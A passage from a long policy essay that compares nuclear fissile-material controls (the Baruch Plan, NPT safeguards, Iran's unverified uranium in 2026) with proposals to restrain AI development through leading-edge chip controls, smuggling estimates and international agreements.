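In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not then get past the Soviet veto in the Security Council. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, gives reason to doubt that better drafting would have helped. In August 1945 Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up American weapons either.

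Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure of international control "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and by mid-1946 the American government had given up whatever hope it had. Zaidi and Dafoe also find that some support for international control was tenuous or cynical, so endorsements of it are weak evidence that governments would have carried it out.

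The chokepoint therefore failed for political reasons before anyone could test whether it would work physically, and the opportunity to try it was brief. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, had warned in 1944 that the American and British lead would last no more than three or four years, according to *The Manhattan Project*. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The UN commission ended in 1952, and a much weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), followed in 1957, according to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a 2026 forum post.

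### The treaty, the inspectors and the suppliers

The system that emerged is close to the one Barnard and colleagues had rejected. Countries own their plants and promise not to misuse them, and the IAEA sends inspectors. The main promises are in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. States without nuclear weapons agree never to acquire them and to place all their nuclear material under inspection. In return, they keep the right to civil nuclear technology, and the five states the treaty recognises as armed (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise to negotiate on disarmament.

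In 2024 the IAEA carried out safeguards, meaning inspections and related checks, in 190 states, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, accept safeguards only for particular facilities and materials. The five nuclear-armed states that the treaty recognises accept them voluntarily at facilities they choose. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty and expelled the last inspectors in 2009.

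In 1974 India set off a nuclear explosion using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments. They agree on lists of equipment and materials that they will export only under certain conditions, and promise particular restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. Like CoCom, the Western embargo group of the Cold War, the group has no treaty and works by consensus. In 2008 its members exempted India from one of their main rules.

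Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) find that the most significant changes in the inspection system came after 1991. That year, inspectors entering Iraq after the Gulf War discovered a large secret weapons programme, some of it on a site their colleagues had been visiting regularly. Until then, inspectors had mostly checked that the material a country declared was still there, which doesn't help find a hidden plant. States can now choose to sign an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and take environmental samples to look for traces of undeclared work.

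### What counts as timely detection

The IAEA needs to know how much missing material matters and how quickly it must notice the loss. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material at which the agency can't rule out someone making one nuclear explosive. "Conversion time" is how long it would take to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. The agency publishes both figures in its safeguards glossary, along with its detection goals.

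| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in pure compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same | 1 month |
| Either material in used reactor fuel | The same amounts | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

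Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium, and the IAEA counts uranium as highly enriched once that share reaches 20 per cent. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the IAEA's reasoning that detection time should roughly match conversion time, because the agency assumes a violator has already built and tested every other part of the weapon. A longer detection time may be acceptable in a state where the agency has concluded that no undeclared material or activity exists.

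These goals leave no time for a response, and for the most dangerous materials they are too slow even to ensure detection before the metal parts of a weapon could be ready. Suppose inspectors visit a store of plutonium metal every 30 days and somebody removes 8 kg at a random moment. In two cases out of three, the next visit comes more than ten days later, by which time the parts could be ready. The agency's assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, and a state that had never built a weapon would probably take longer. But while monthly inspection can deter a well-prepared state, it can't reliably warn others in time to intervene, so they have a strong interest in the state not having such material at all.

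Plutonium is also difficult to count in a large plant. If a reprocessing plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals and stay on site continuously, which brings them closer to the small army that Barnard and colleagues thought impractical.

### How many states can make it?

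About fifteen states have enrichment or reprocessing plants: the nine with nuclear weapons (the five recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea), and Germany, the Netherlands, Japan, Brazil, Argentina and Iran. The total depends on whether it includes plants that are tiny, idle or, as in Iran, bombed. Fifteen is far too many for a control that requires every producer's cooperation, and two of them, Pakistan and North Korea, have exported nuclear weapons technology or equipment.

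Nearly every state that built nuclear weapons after the United States did so with foreign help or stolen technology. Soviet spies worked inside the American wartime project. The Soviet Union later helped China, and France built Israel's reactor. Wood and colleagues describe how the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan and later to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took the designs from his Dutch employer in the 1970s and later ran a network that sold parts made by companies in several countries.

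Suppliers became more careful after India's test. Under American pressure, France cancelled sales of reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan in the 1970s. But a growing number of countries could manage without a supplier.

Fissile material could also come from existing stocks. The world has roughly 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, nearly all of it in nuclear-armed states. Thieves who obtained one ten-thousandth of that would have about 120 kg, enough for several weapons. The stocks also decay too slowly for waiting to eliminate them. The plutonium used in weapons has a half-life of 24,000 years, longer than most versions of the long reflection, and uranium lasts far longer.

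### The material has no substitute, but the process does

No one has found another material that can replace fissile material in a nuclear weapon. The reason lies in nuclear physics, so the elasticity of substitution within a weapon is probably as close to zero as that of any input.

The processes for making fissile material are easier to replace than the material itself. A state can choose between uranium and plutonium, and it can enrich uranium in several ways. In 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had revived an enrichment method that the United States had used during the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. Exporters had paid little attention to the equipment because they assumed nobody would choose such an old method. Export controls therefore have to cover equipment for obsolete methods as well as for the best ones.

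### Could others see a secret programme in time?

The wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee was almost impossible to overlook. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who describes a plant that employed some 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres under one roof and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, Kemp writes, a few dozen people could build a centrifuge plant that made enough enriched uranium for one bomb a year, fit in a school cafeteria and ran on a single diesel generator. Barnard and colleagues had thought this change unlikely, but it happened in about twenty years.

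A secret centrifuge plant gives off little of the heat that reveals a large data centre, and from outside it looks like any other workshop. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, calls detecting a secret centrifuge programme "enormously difficult". Even so, outsiders discovered most of the known secret programmes before the states running them had a bomb.

| Programme | When outsiders found it | Its condition then | What followed |
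|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 1960 | Reactor under construction | American questions and visits; armed by about 1967 |
| South Africa | 1977 | Test site ready, no finished bomb | Test called off; built six bombs, later dismantled them |
| Pakistan | By 1979 | Enrichment plant under construction | American aid cut, then restored; armed by the late 1980s |
| Iraq | 1991 | Large programme, no bomb | Inspectors dismantled it after a war |
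| North Korea, plutonium | 1992 | Perhaps enough for one or two bombs | Freeze agreed in 1994; first test in 2006 |
| Iran | 2002 | Enrichment plant under construction | Talks, sanctions, sabotage and bombing; no known bomb |
| Libya | By 2003 | Parts bought, no working plant | Government gave up the programme |
| Syria | 2007 | Reactor nearly finished | Israel bombed it |
| North Korea, enrichment | 2010 | Plant already built | No effective response |

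In eight of these nine cases, outsiders found the work before the first test or known weapon, although North Korea may already have had enough plutonium for a bomb. Four of the eight programmes still produced weapons, so the response failed more often than detection did. For example, the United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 because of its enrichment plant, but restored the aid when it wanted Pakistan's help after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Iraq is less reassuring than its place in the table suggests, because the full programme came to light only after Iraq had invaded Kuwait and lost a war.

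These late or hesitant responses did less harm because the bombs took so long to build. The long building times are surprising, because the technology was getting easier. The United States built its first bomb in about three years and the Soviet Union in four. The Acheson committee, which oversaw Barnard and colleagues, thought a well-equipped country might manage it in five. Pakistan, which decided to build a bomb in 1972, needed about fifteen years, and North Korea more than twenty. Both were poorer countries working in secret with smuggled equipment, and neither was spending on the scale of a great power at war. The build-around time thus depends on which country is trying, and it may be much shorter than these recent cases suggest if Japan or Germany ever decides to build a bomb.

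### Why only nine?

President Kennedy said in March 1963 that he was haunted by the possibility of ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There were six nuclear powers by 1975, or seven if India counted as one after its test. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. South Africa gave up its bombs, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan sent back the ones they had inherited from the Soviet Union.

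Kennedy's figures are an imperfect baseline. He was arguing for a test ban and described what might happen without one, and such forecasts often began with lists of countries that had the necessary industry, whether or not they wanted a bomb. The pace of new arrivals is better evidence. Five states armed themselves between 1945 and 1964, or one every four years. Four more did so by the end of the 1980s, and only North Korea has since. The slowdown is real, but restraint that must hold for a very long time would need an even lower rate. If one new state armed itself every 36 years on average, the chance of a century without any would be about 6 per cent. (A single case is very little evidence for a rate, of course.)

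Supporters of supply control can point to Libya. Its government wanted a bomb and had money and crates of parts from Khan's network, but it never had a working plant. It surrendered the parts, and the United States shipped them to Oak Ridge (pictured in the Belfer Center's *Nonproliferation Strategy in the Centrifuge Age*). Supply control has worked even better against non-state groups. No terrorist organisation is known to have made fissile material or obtained enough for a bomb, though several probably would have if the ingredients were as common as in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario.

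Kemp thinks supply control explains much less about states. He and his colleagues studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. In an interview, MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says technology was once a barrier, but the barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary manufacturing caught up with the needs of a basic centrifuge. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources that many or most developing countries could now assemble. His article draws on the history of twenty countries. At least eleven of them have no nuclear weapons, since only nine states do, so something other than inability must be restraining them.

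Kemp attributes these states' restraint to their motives. Most seem satisfied with being able to build a weapon later, and they value their trade and security ties with countries that oppose proliferation. Many also regard forgoing nuclear weapons as part of being a responsible country. Kemp wants governments to address the threats and the desire for status that make leaders want a bomb.

This is persuasive about capability, but the record doesn't show that a state could build a bomb unnoticed. Pakistan is the only country whose first bombs used uranium from centrifuges, and it started with stolen designs and bought parts abroad. Building a few centrifuges for a civil programme is also easier than running a secret plant for years. Kemp says a state must know how to manage research and development. He thinks Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed at that, and that controls on technology can make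 such weaknesses worse. LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* says Kemp's call to rely less on restricting supply deserves substantial debate, but notes that this dispute has divided American specialists since 1945 and that one article is unlikely to settle it.

Security guarantees also affect motives, because a country that trusts a nuclear-armed ally to defend it has less reason to build its own weapons. Japan is the clearest case. It has enrichment and reprocessing plants and more than 8 tonnes of separated plutonium on its territory, over a thousand significant quantities, so the chokepoint hardly restrains it. The American alliance is an obvious reason it has no bomb, along with public feeling since Hiroshima. North Korea built a bomb even though it had much less technology and faced far stricter denial.

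But guarantees don't fully explain which countries built nuclear weapons either. Britain and France built them while allied to the United States. Sweden and Switzerland, which had no formal guarantee, seriously considered nuclear weapons but gave up the idea. Most countries have never had a nuclear weapons programme.

In South Korea, supply restrictions and political pressure worked together. When the United States began withdrawing troops in the early 1970s, the government started a secret weapons programme and arranged to buy a French reprocessing plant. Washington threatened the alliance and its support for South Korea's civil reactors, and France dropped the sale. South Korea could not quickly make plutonium on its own, which gave the threats time to work, and its dependence on the United States made them serious.

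That combination seems the best explanation of the wider record. Denying equipment stopped very few determined states, but it made their projects more expensive and delayed them by years, which gave allies time to apply pressure and leaders time to change their minds. Whether a state that could build nuclear weapons did so depended mostly on the threats it feared and the countries it depended on.

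### Iran in late 2026

Iran enriched uranium openly for years while IAEA inspectors watched. A 2015 agreement limited enrichment to 3.67 per cent, but the United States left it in 2018 and Iran later exceeded the limit. The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, a short step from the 90 per cent usual in weapons. CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile* reports that no other state without nuclear weapons had enriched uranium to that level. At 60 per cent, the stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities, which agrees with the agency's figure of about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

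On 12 June Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit the next day. On 13 June Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joined in. Inspectors have never seen the plant, and Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*, reports that they still don't know exactly where it is.

Iran suspended cooperation after the strikes. In September 2025 it agreed in Cairo to a process for resuming inspections, but it stopped carrying out the agreement after the UN restored its sanctions later that month. It formally cancelled the agreement in November, after the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding information about the stock, according to *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025). A second war began on 28 February 2026.

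The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) said in its report of 4 June 2026 that it "cannot provide any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium (quoted in WTOP News, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities*, 2026). In the same report, the agency said it had reminded Iran of its duty to account for the bombed sites "without delay" (IAEA, 2026). The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) described the situation as a near-total loss of monitoring. In September the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years.

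By 13 November 2026 the agency still could not verify the 440.9 kg or a further 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium, or conclude that nobody had diverted any of it, according to a restricted report seen by Bloomberg and described in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that inspectors had visited the Bushehr power station in September but no other facility. The agency is supposed to verify highly enriched uranium every month, but had been unable to do so for seventeen months.

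None of this proves that Iran is building a bomb. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly points out that a failure to verify isn't evidence of diversion, and that 440.9 kg is an estimate for June 2025, not a current inventory. Iran says its aims are peaceful. Before the 2025 war, the agency had reported no sign of an ongoing, systematic weapons programme, although it believes Iran had an organised one until 2003.

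The strikes on Iran were a response to a suspected bypass, but they disrupted the inspections that could detect one. Before the strikes, inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost every day. The bombing destroyed or damaged all three operating enrichment plants, and IAEA head Rafael Grossi said it had considerably delayed Iran's ability to get a weapon. But he added that a country with the knowledge can rebuild. The attackers gained time but lost the ability to tell how much of it remains. If Iran still has its stock of enriched uranium, it has already done much of the enrichment work.

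Inspections may also be harder to restore because Iran now associates them with attack. Twice in eighteen months, military action followed findings by the agency, and Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover. It argues that it need not accept full monitoring while under threat. Four Western governments had already taken the opposite view in September. Their statement, the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), says that no circumstances allow Iran to suspend these obligations, and cites the agency's view that there is now no technical or safety reason to keep inspectors out. The four governments may be right in law, but a government that expects inspectors' reports to guide further air strikes has a strong reason to keep inspectors away.

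### The verdict on fissile material

| Criterion | In 1946 | In late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | The United States, with British and Canadian partners | About fifteen states, with more able to join them | Failed within a generation |
| No substitute | None known | None for the material, several processes for making it | Passes, and physics should keep it so |
| Bypass visible | Plants the size of a town | Small plants, better inspectors, no access in Iran | Often passes, but response is unreliable |
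| Long build-around time | Four or five years for a great power | A decade or more for recent newcomers, perhaps weeks for a prepared state with a stock | Depends on the state |

A law of nature prevents other materials from replacing fissile material in nuclear weapons, but the small number of producers and the visibility of production depended on the engineering of the 1940s. The difficulty of enriching uranium delayed the spread of weapons for several decades, which was a great benefit, but it would be a poor basis for a restraint meant to last for centuries.

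Civil and military uses are much easier to separate at a power station than at a plant that enriches uranium or reprocesses fuel. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty protects a member's right to civil nuclear energy. Iran could therefore enrich uranium close to weapons grade in declared plants and call the work peaceful. But a country can have nuclear electricity without such plants. More than half of the approximately thirty countries that run nuclear power stations neither enrich uranium nor reprocess fuel. Iran's own power station at Bushehr runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent, and inspectors could still visit it when almost every other Iranian site was closed to them.

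Barnard and colleagues wanted to make that division permanent by giving all the dangerous plants to an international owner. Without such an owner, a country that buys fuel has to trust its supplier, and some governments cite that risk when they insist on enriching uranium themselves. In 2019 the IAEA opened a fuel bank in Kazakhstan for countries whose supplies fail for political reasons. It holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about enough to fill one large reactor once.

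## Can control of leading-edge chips restrain AI development?

Making the most advanced chips has become harder, unlike enriching uranium, which grew easier until about fifteen states could do it. In the early 2000s more than twenty companies could make leading-edge processors. Today only TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States can, because each generation needs a more expensive factory and the other companies gave up.

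AI developers need leading-edge chips in bulk, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board expects them to rely even more on computing power as their systems gain wider abilities. Officials can also count chips and withhold them, as Sastry and colleagues stressed. The United States has withheld its best chips from China since 2022 to stay ahead. Two recent proposals would use chips to restrain AI development everywhere, including in the United States.

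### Five stages and their makers

A company such as Nvidia first designs the processor. A factory then prints the circuit onto a silicon wafer, layer by layer, using a lithography machine that projects a shrunken image of the pattern. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres for the light in older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Finally, a packaging plant joins the processor and the memory on a shared base.

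| Stage | Main makers | Rough shares, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia; also Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei | Nvidia well over half of AI computing capacity |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | ASML 100% of sales |
| Fabrication | TSMC; also Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC | TSMC about 90% of the most advanced processors |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | SK Hynix about half, the other two nearly all the rest |
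| Packaging | TSMC; also ASE, Amkor and Intel | TSMC a large majority for AI chips |

These figures are rounded, and industry estimates differ in what they count. EUV lithography is the narrowest stage, because only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines. ASML buys its mirrors from Zeiss and its lasers from Trumpf, both German companies, and develops its light sources in California. The Dutch, German and American governments could therefore each interrupt production.

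ASML's monopoly on EUV machines can restrain chip production only slowly, though, because chipmakers already own machines that will run for many years as long as ASML keeps sending spare parts and engineers. Refusing to sell new machines would mainly keep newcomers out. To stop the supply of new AI chips within months, governments would have to control the factories, which means dealing with TSMC and its few rivals or with the three big memory makers.

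Some AI chips are also made without EUV. A factory can print fine patterns with a DUV machine by exposing the same layer several times, although this takes longer and spoils more chips. SMIC makes Huawei's AI processors this way. Only the best AI chips require EUV, so a count of suppliers that could each support a dangerous project has to include SMIC.

Memory may now limit Chinese production more than lithography does. According to the Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, the Chinese company CXMT has begun making HBM3, a generation of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. A processor without enough fast memory spends much of its time waiting for data. An excluded buyer therefore has to solve several hard problems.

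### China's attempt to build its own machines

China has not been able to buy an EUV machine since 2019, when the Dutch government, under American pressure, declined to license a sale. Its efforts since then are the best available evidence of how long a rich and determined state needs to get around this chokepoint.

In July 2026 The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* reported that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, had begun mass-producing immersion machines, the most capable kind in the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) technology. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, while ASML sells more than a hundred immersion machines a year. The Chinese machine still needs testing, and analysts at JP Morgan Chase quoted by The Straits Times doubt that a handful of machines shows China can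 make tools accurate, fast and reliable enough over thousands of wafer runs for high-volume production. Chinese chipmakers still buy DUV machines from ASML, which made about 16 per cent of its sales in China in the first half of 2026.

EUV is much further off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen. The machine produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

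A second effort became public in October 2026, when the start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV light source. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reports the company's claim that 90 per cent of the source is Chinese, and puts it three to five years from mass production. ASML's current machines use sources of roughly 500 watts or more. A dimmer source takes longer to expose each wafer. At 15 watts, exposure would take more than thirty times as long, so a factory would need dozens of machines to match one of ASML's.

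ASML's history gives a rough estimate of how long developing a working EUV machine might still take. Its early machines had light sources of about 10 watts in 2011. It demonstrated a 250-watt source in 2017, and chipmakers began using EUV in volume around 2019. At that pace, a country with a 15-watt source in 2026 would reach volume production around 2034. Chinese engineers could be quicker, since they know the method works and some of them used to work for ASML. But the light source is only one part of the machine, and the mirrors may be just as difficult to make.

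If China succeeds in the early 2030s, the build-around time will have been some eleven to fifteen years. Under the timing condition, that would be ample time for detection and response. Newspapers have covered the programme for years, but nobody has a response that would stop it. The holders have already refused to sell the machine, and they can slow the programme further by withholding parts and servicing, but a large nuclear-armed state can keep paying engineers for as long as it likes. A long build-around time does little more than give others time to negotiate with such a state.

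### How many chips have leaked?

A buyer who can't make the chips may still obtain them illegally. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China (90 per cent interval 290,000 to 1.6 million). That is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and roughly what xAI, a leading American developer, had. The annual flow grew from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because the chips had become more powerful.

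Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. First, it added up the chips that left lawful supply according to indictments and news reports, discounted allegations that may be false or exaggerated, and scaled up for undetected cases. This gave a median of 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers in the Chinese market by the amount each probably sells, which gave a median of 700,000. The two estimates should roughly agree, since every smuggled chip must both leave lawful supply and reach a user, and they do. The final estimate combines them, with more weight on the first.

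The weak point in Epoch AI's estimate of diverted chips is the detection rate. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have found between 10 and 80 per cent of these chips, with 25 per cent as the middle guess, an assumption based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The known cases come to about 280,000 H100-equivalents. If all of them are genuine, the total would be 350,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and 2.8 million at 10 per cent.

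Agreement with other estimates only modestly supports Epoch AI's total. Epoch AI compares it with an estimate of 452,000 by an analyst at ChinaTalk. But that analyst started from an earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security, which also inspired Epoch AI's model of the sellers, so all three could share the same mistake.

China's total stock of computing power is also uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts it at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely. A separate calculation based on the demands of Chinese AI models gave nearly the same number, though ChinaTalk strongly doubts that it is accurate to much better than an order of magnitude. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be 24 per cent of ChinaTalk's total, but about a third of the smaller total Epoch AI uses, which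 excludes remote access. The Hindustan Times cites an Institute for Progress estimate that smuggling supplies a fifth of China's computing power and remote access nearly a quarter.

Chip controls have done a good deal to weaken China as a rival, leaving it with a small fraction of American computing power. But they have failed to restrain AI development, because a leak as large as a leading developer's entire stock of chips is enough to continue it. This is not a fair test of what a committed effort could do. American policy has swung between tightening and loosening, partly because of bargaining over rare earths. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* finds the policy in December 2026 still divided between making deals with China and enforcing the controls strictly, with a middle path the most likely. Epoch AI notes that selling smuggled chips isn't illegal within China. If Beijing enforced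 the same rules as Washington, smugglers would lose their main market.

### The chips already sold

An agreement has to deal with every chip sold before it takes effect. Controlling the factories does not help with those chips, so inspectors have to find them.

Proponents are optimistic that governments could account for the relevant chips. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, report that about 99 per cent of the relevant computing is in large data centres that countries could declare. Astral Codex Ten gives a similar figure, 98.5 per cent, for chips the two countries could locate. Both figures are far above the 15 per cent in Epoch AI's public catalogue because governments can demand sales records that outsiders never see. However, they depend on cooperation between honest owners and competent officials, which no government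 has yet tried.

Suppose they succeed and 1.5 per cent of the chips remain hidden. By Epoch AI's figures, the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the hidden stock would be 330,000. An H100 performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. The largest training runs up to 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which 330,000 H100s could complete in about six weeks if they worked together well. Scattering them among small sites to avoid detection would slow them down, but an evader could still repeat the largest training runs of 2025 even if 98.5 per cent of the world's chips had been found.

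Hidden chips wear out. If 10 per cent fail each year and the owner can't replace them, about 35 per cent will still work after ten years. This attrition would greatly help enforcement if a dangerous system always needed the same amount of computing.

### The falling need for computing

Control of leading-edge chips doesn't restrain AI development, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), compared more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computing power needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold fall each year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

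If an actor has a share *f* of the computing that a capability requires today, and that requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, the actor has enough computing after ln(1/*f*) / ln(*r*) years. With 1 per cent of the computing and a threefold yearly fall, this takes 4.605 / 1.099, or 4.2 years.

| Share of the needed computing | Need falls 1.3-fold a year | 1.8-fold | Threefold | Sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
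| 10% | 8.8 years | 3.9 years | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 1% | 17.6 years | 7.8 years | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 0.1% | 26.3 years | 11.8 years | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |

Each tenfold cut in an actor's computing adds the same number of years of delay, while slowing the fall in the computing needed multiplies the whole delay. If the computing needed falls threefold a year, finding nine-tenths of the remaining hidden chips adds about two years. Slowing that rate from threefold to 1.3-fold makes every delay in the table more than four times as long. On these figures, controlling research matters at least as much as controlling chips if the restraint must last.

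Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which leaves out later gains from training models to reason and use tools, so the true rate of algorithmic progress may be higher than they estimated. But the rate may be lower for a small hidden project. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested important innovations from the same period and found that most of the total gain came from changes whose benefit grows with the size of the model. They found that progress for small models had been much slower than the overall estimate suggests.

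A halt would probably slow progress for other reasons too. Testing new methods takes a lot of chips, investors would stop paying for research that nobody could turn into a product, and an evader would have fewer published discoveries to copy. But companies still allowed to run existing models would want to run them more cheaply, and some of the techniques they found would also make training cheaper. Nobody has measured the rate of progress under a halt, so the 1.3-fold column is only an illustration. Even at that rate, the hidden stock that shrinks to 35 per cent in ten years would end up with almost five times its original effective computing power.

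The record of Chinese developers shows that a chip shortage may do little to delay a developer close behind the leaders. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, but the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. If efficiency improved threefold a year, making up a 16-fold shortage through efficiency alone would take two and a half years. If it improved sixfold a year, that would take about a year and a half.

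Part of the difference is that one company uses only some of its country's chips for any one model. Chinese developers also train on American chips, and 80,000 Hours argues that they couldn't keep up without such help. The new controls of late 2026 may test this. According to the Hindustan Times, Tencent's president has said that its model training will slow, and smaller companies such as DeepSeek face worse problems, though the largest have stockpiled Nvidia chips. A follower can also study what the leader has done, whereas a developer evading a halt would have no leader to study if everyone else complied.

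Ordinary computers are a less serious substitute for now. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay defending Plan A, reports that the largest successful training run across separate locations reached only about 0.1 per cent of the frontier scale, and used specialised AI chips. It cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on phones and personal computers would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's supply. No government could organise that secretly, so inspectors do not need to monitor people's phones. But if the computing needed to train that model fell threefold a year, 0.05 to 0.1 per cent of the world's devices would be enough after 4.2 years. That is still millions of machines, but a large botnet (a network of computers taken over by criminals) can also include millions.

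### Two plans that use chips for restraint

The first plan tries to stop the fall in the computing needed, and the second tries to stay ahead of it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a November 2025 draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think that superintelligent AI built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that finds existing AI chips, gathers them in monitored facilities and tracks each new one. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using existing AI systems. The coalition would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder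 to verify.

The MIRI draft sets a strict upper limit on training. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times what the draft would allow. The limit is low because nobody knows how much training makes a system dangerous, and because better algorithms will make training runs at the limit more capable over time. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a training run at the limit could match DeepSeek-R1 after about fifteen months.

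A low compute limit is also harder to enforce. A thousand H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in 29 days, and a site of that size is too small for satellites to find reliably, so inspectors would have to rely on tracking the chips, supported by interviews, whistleblowers and spies. If better algorithms forced the coalition to lower the limit a hundredfold, ten chips could exceed it in a month.

The ban on research is meant to prevent this, and it is the hardest part of the draft to enforce. Ideas, unlike chips, are not physical objects, and researchers can develop them with only a notebook until they need to test them.

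By contrast, Plan A, set out in the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario *AI 2040*, would make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. In the scenario, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, and the United States and China audit each other's data centres and chip factories. According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. Rodriguez and Cox put its initial cost at a few billion dollars and say it would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

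When open projects publish their research, a hidden project learns whatever they learn. Plan A allows this because it aims to slow the improvement of algorithms and get most progress from additional chips, which a hidden project can't easily get. As the open projects grow, the hidden one falls further behind.

| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | No superintelligence until it is safe | Superintelligence in 2040, after years of work on safety |
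| Permitted training | Nothing above 10²⁴ operations | Up to a ceiling that both countries raise together |
| New chips | Every chip tracked | Every chip tracked, with many more built |
| Research | Bans on dangerous work | Published for everyone |
| The evader to fear | Anyone who crosses a fixed line | Someone who overtakes the open projects |
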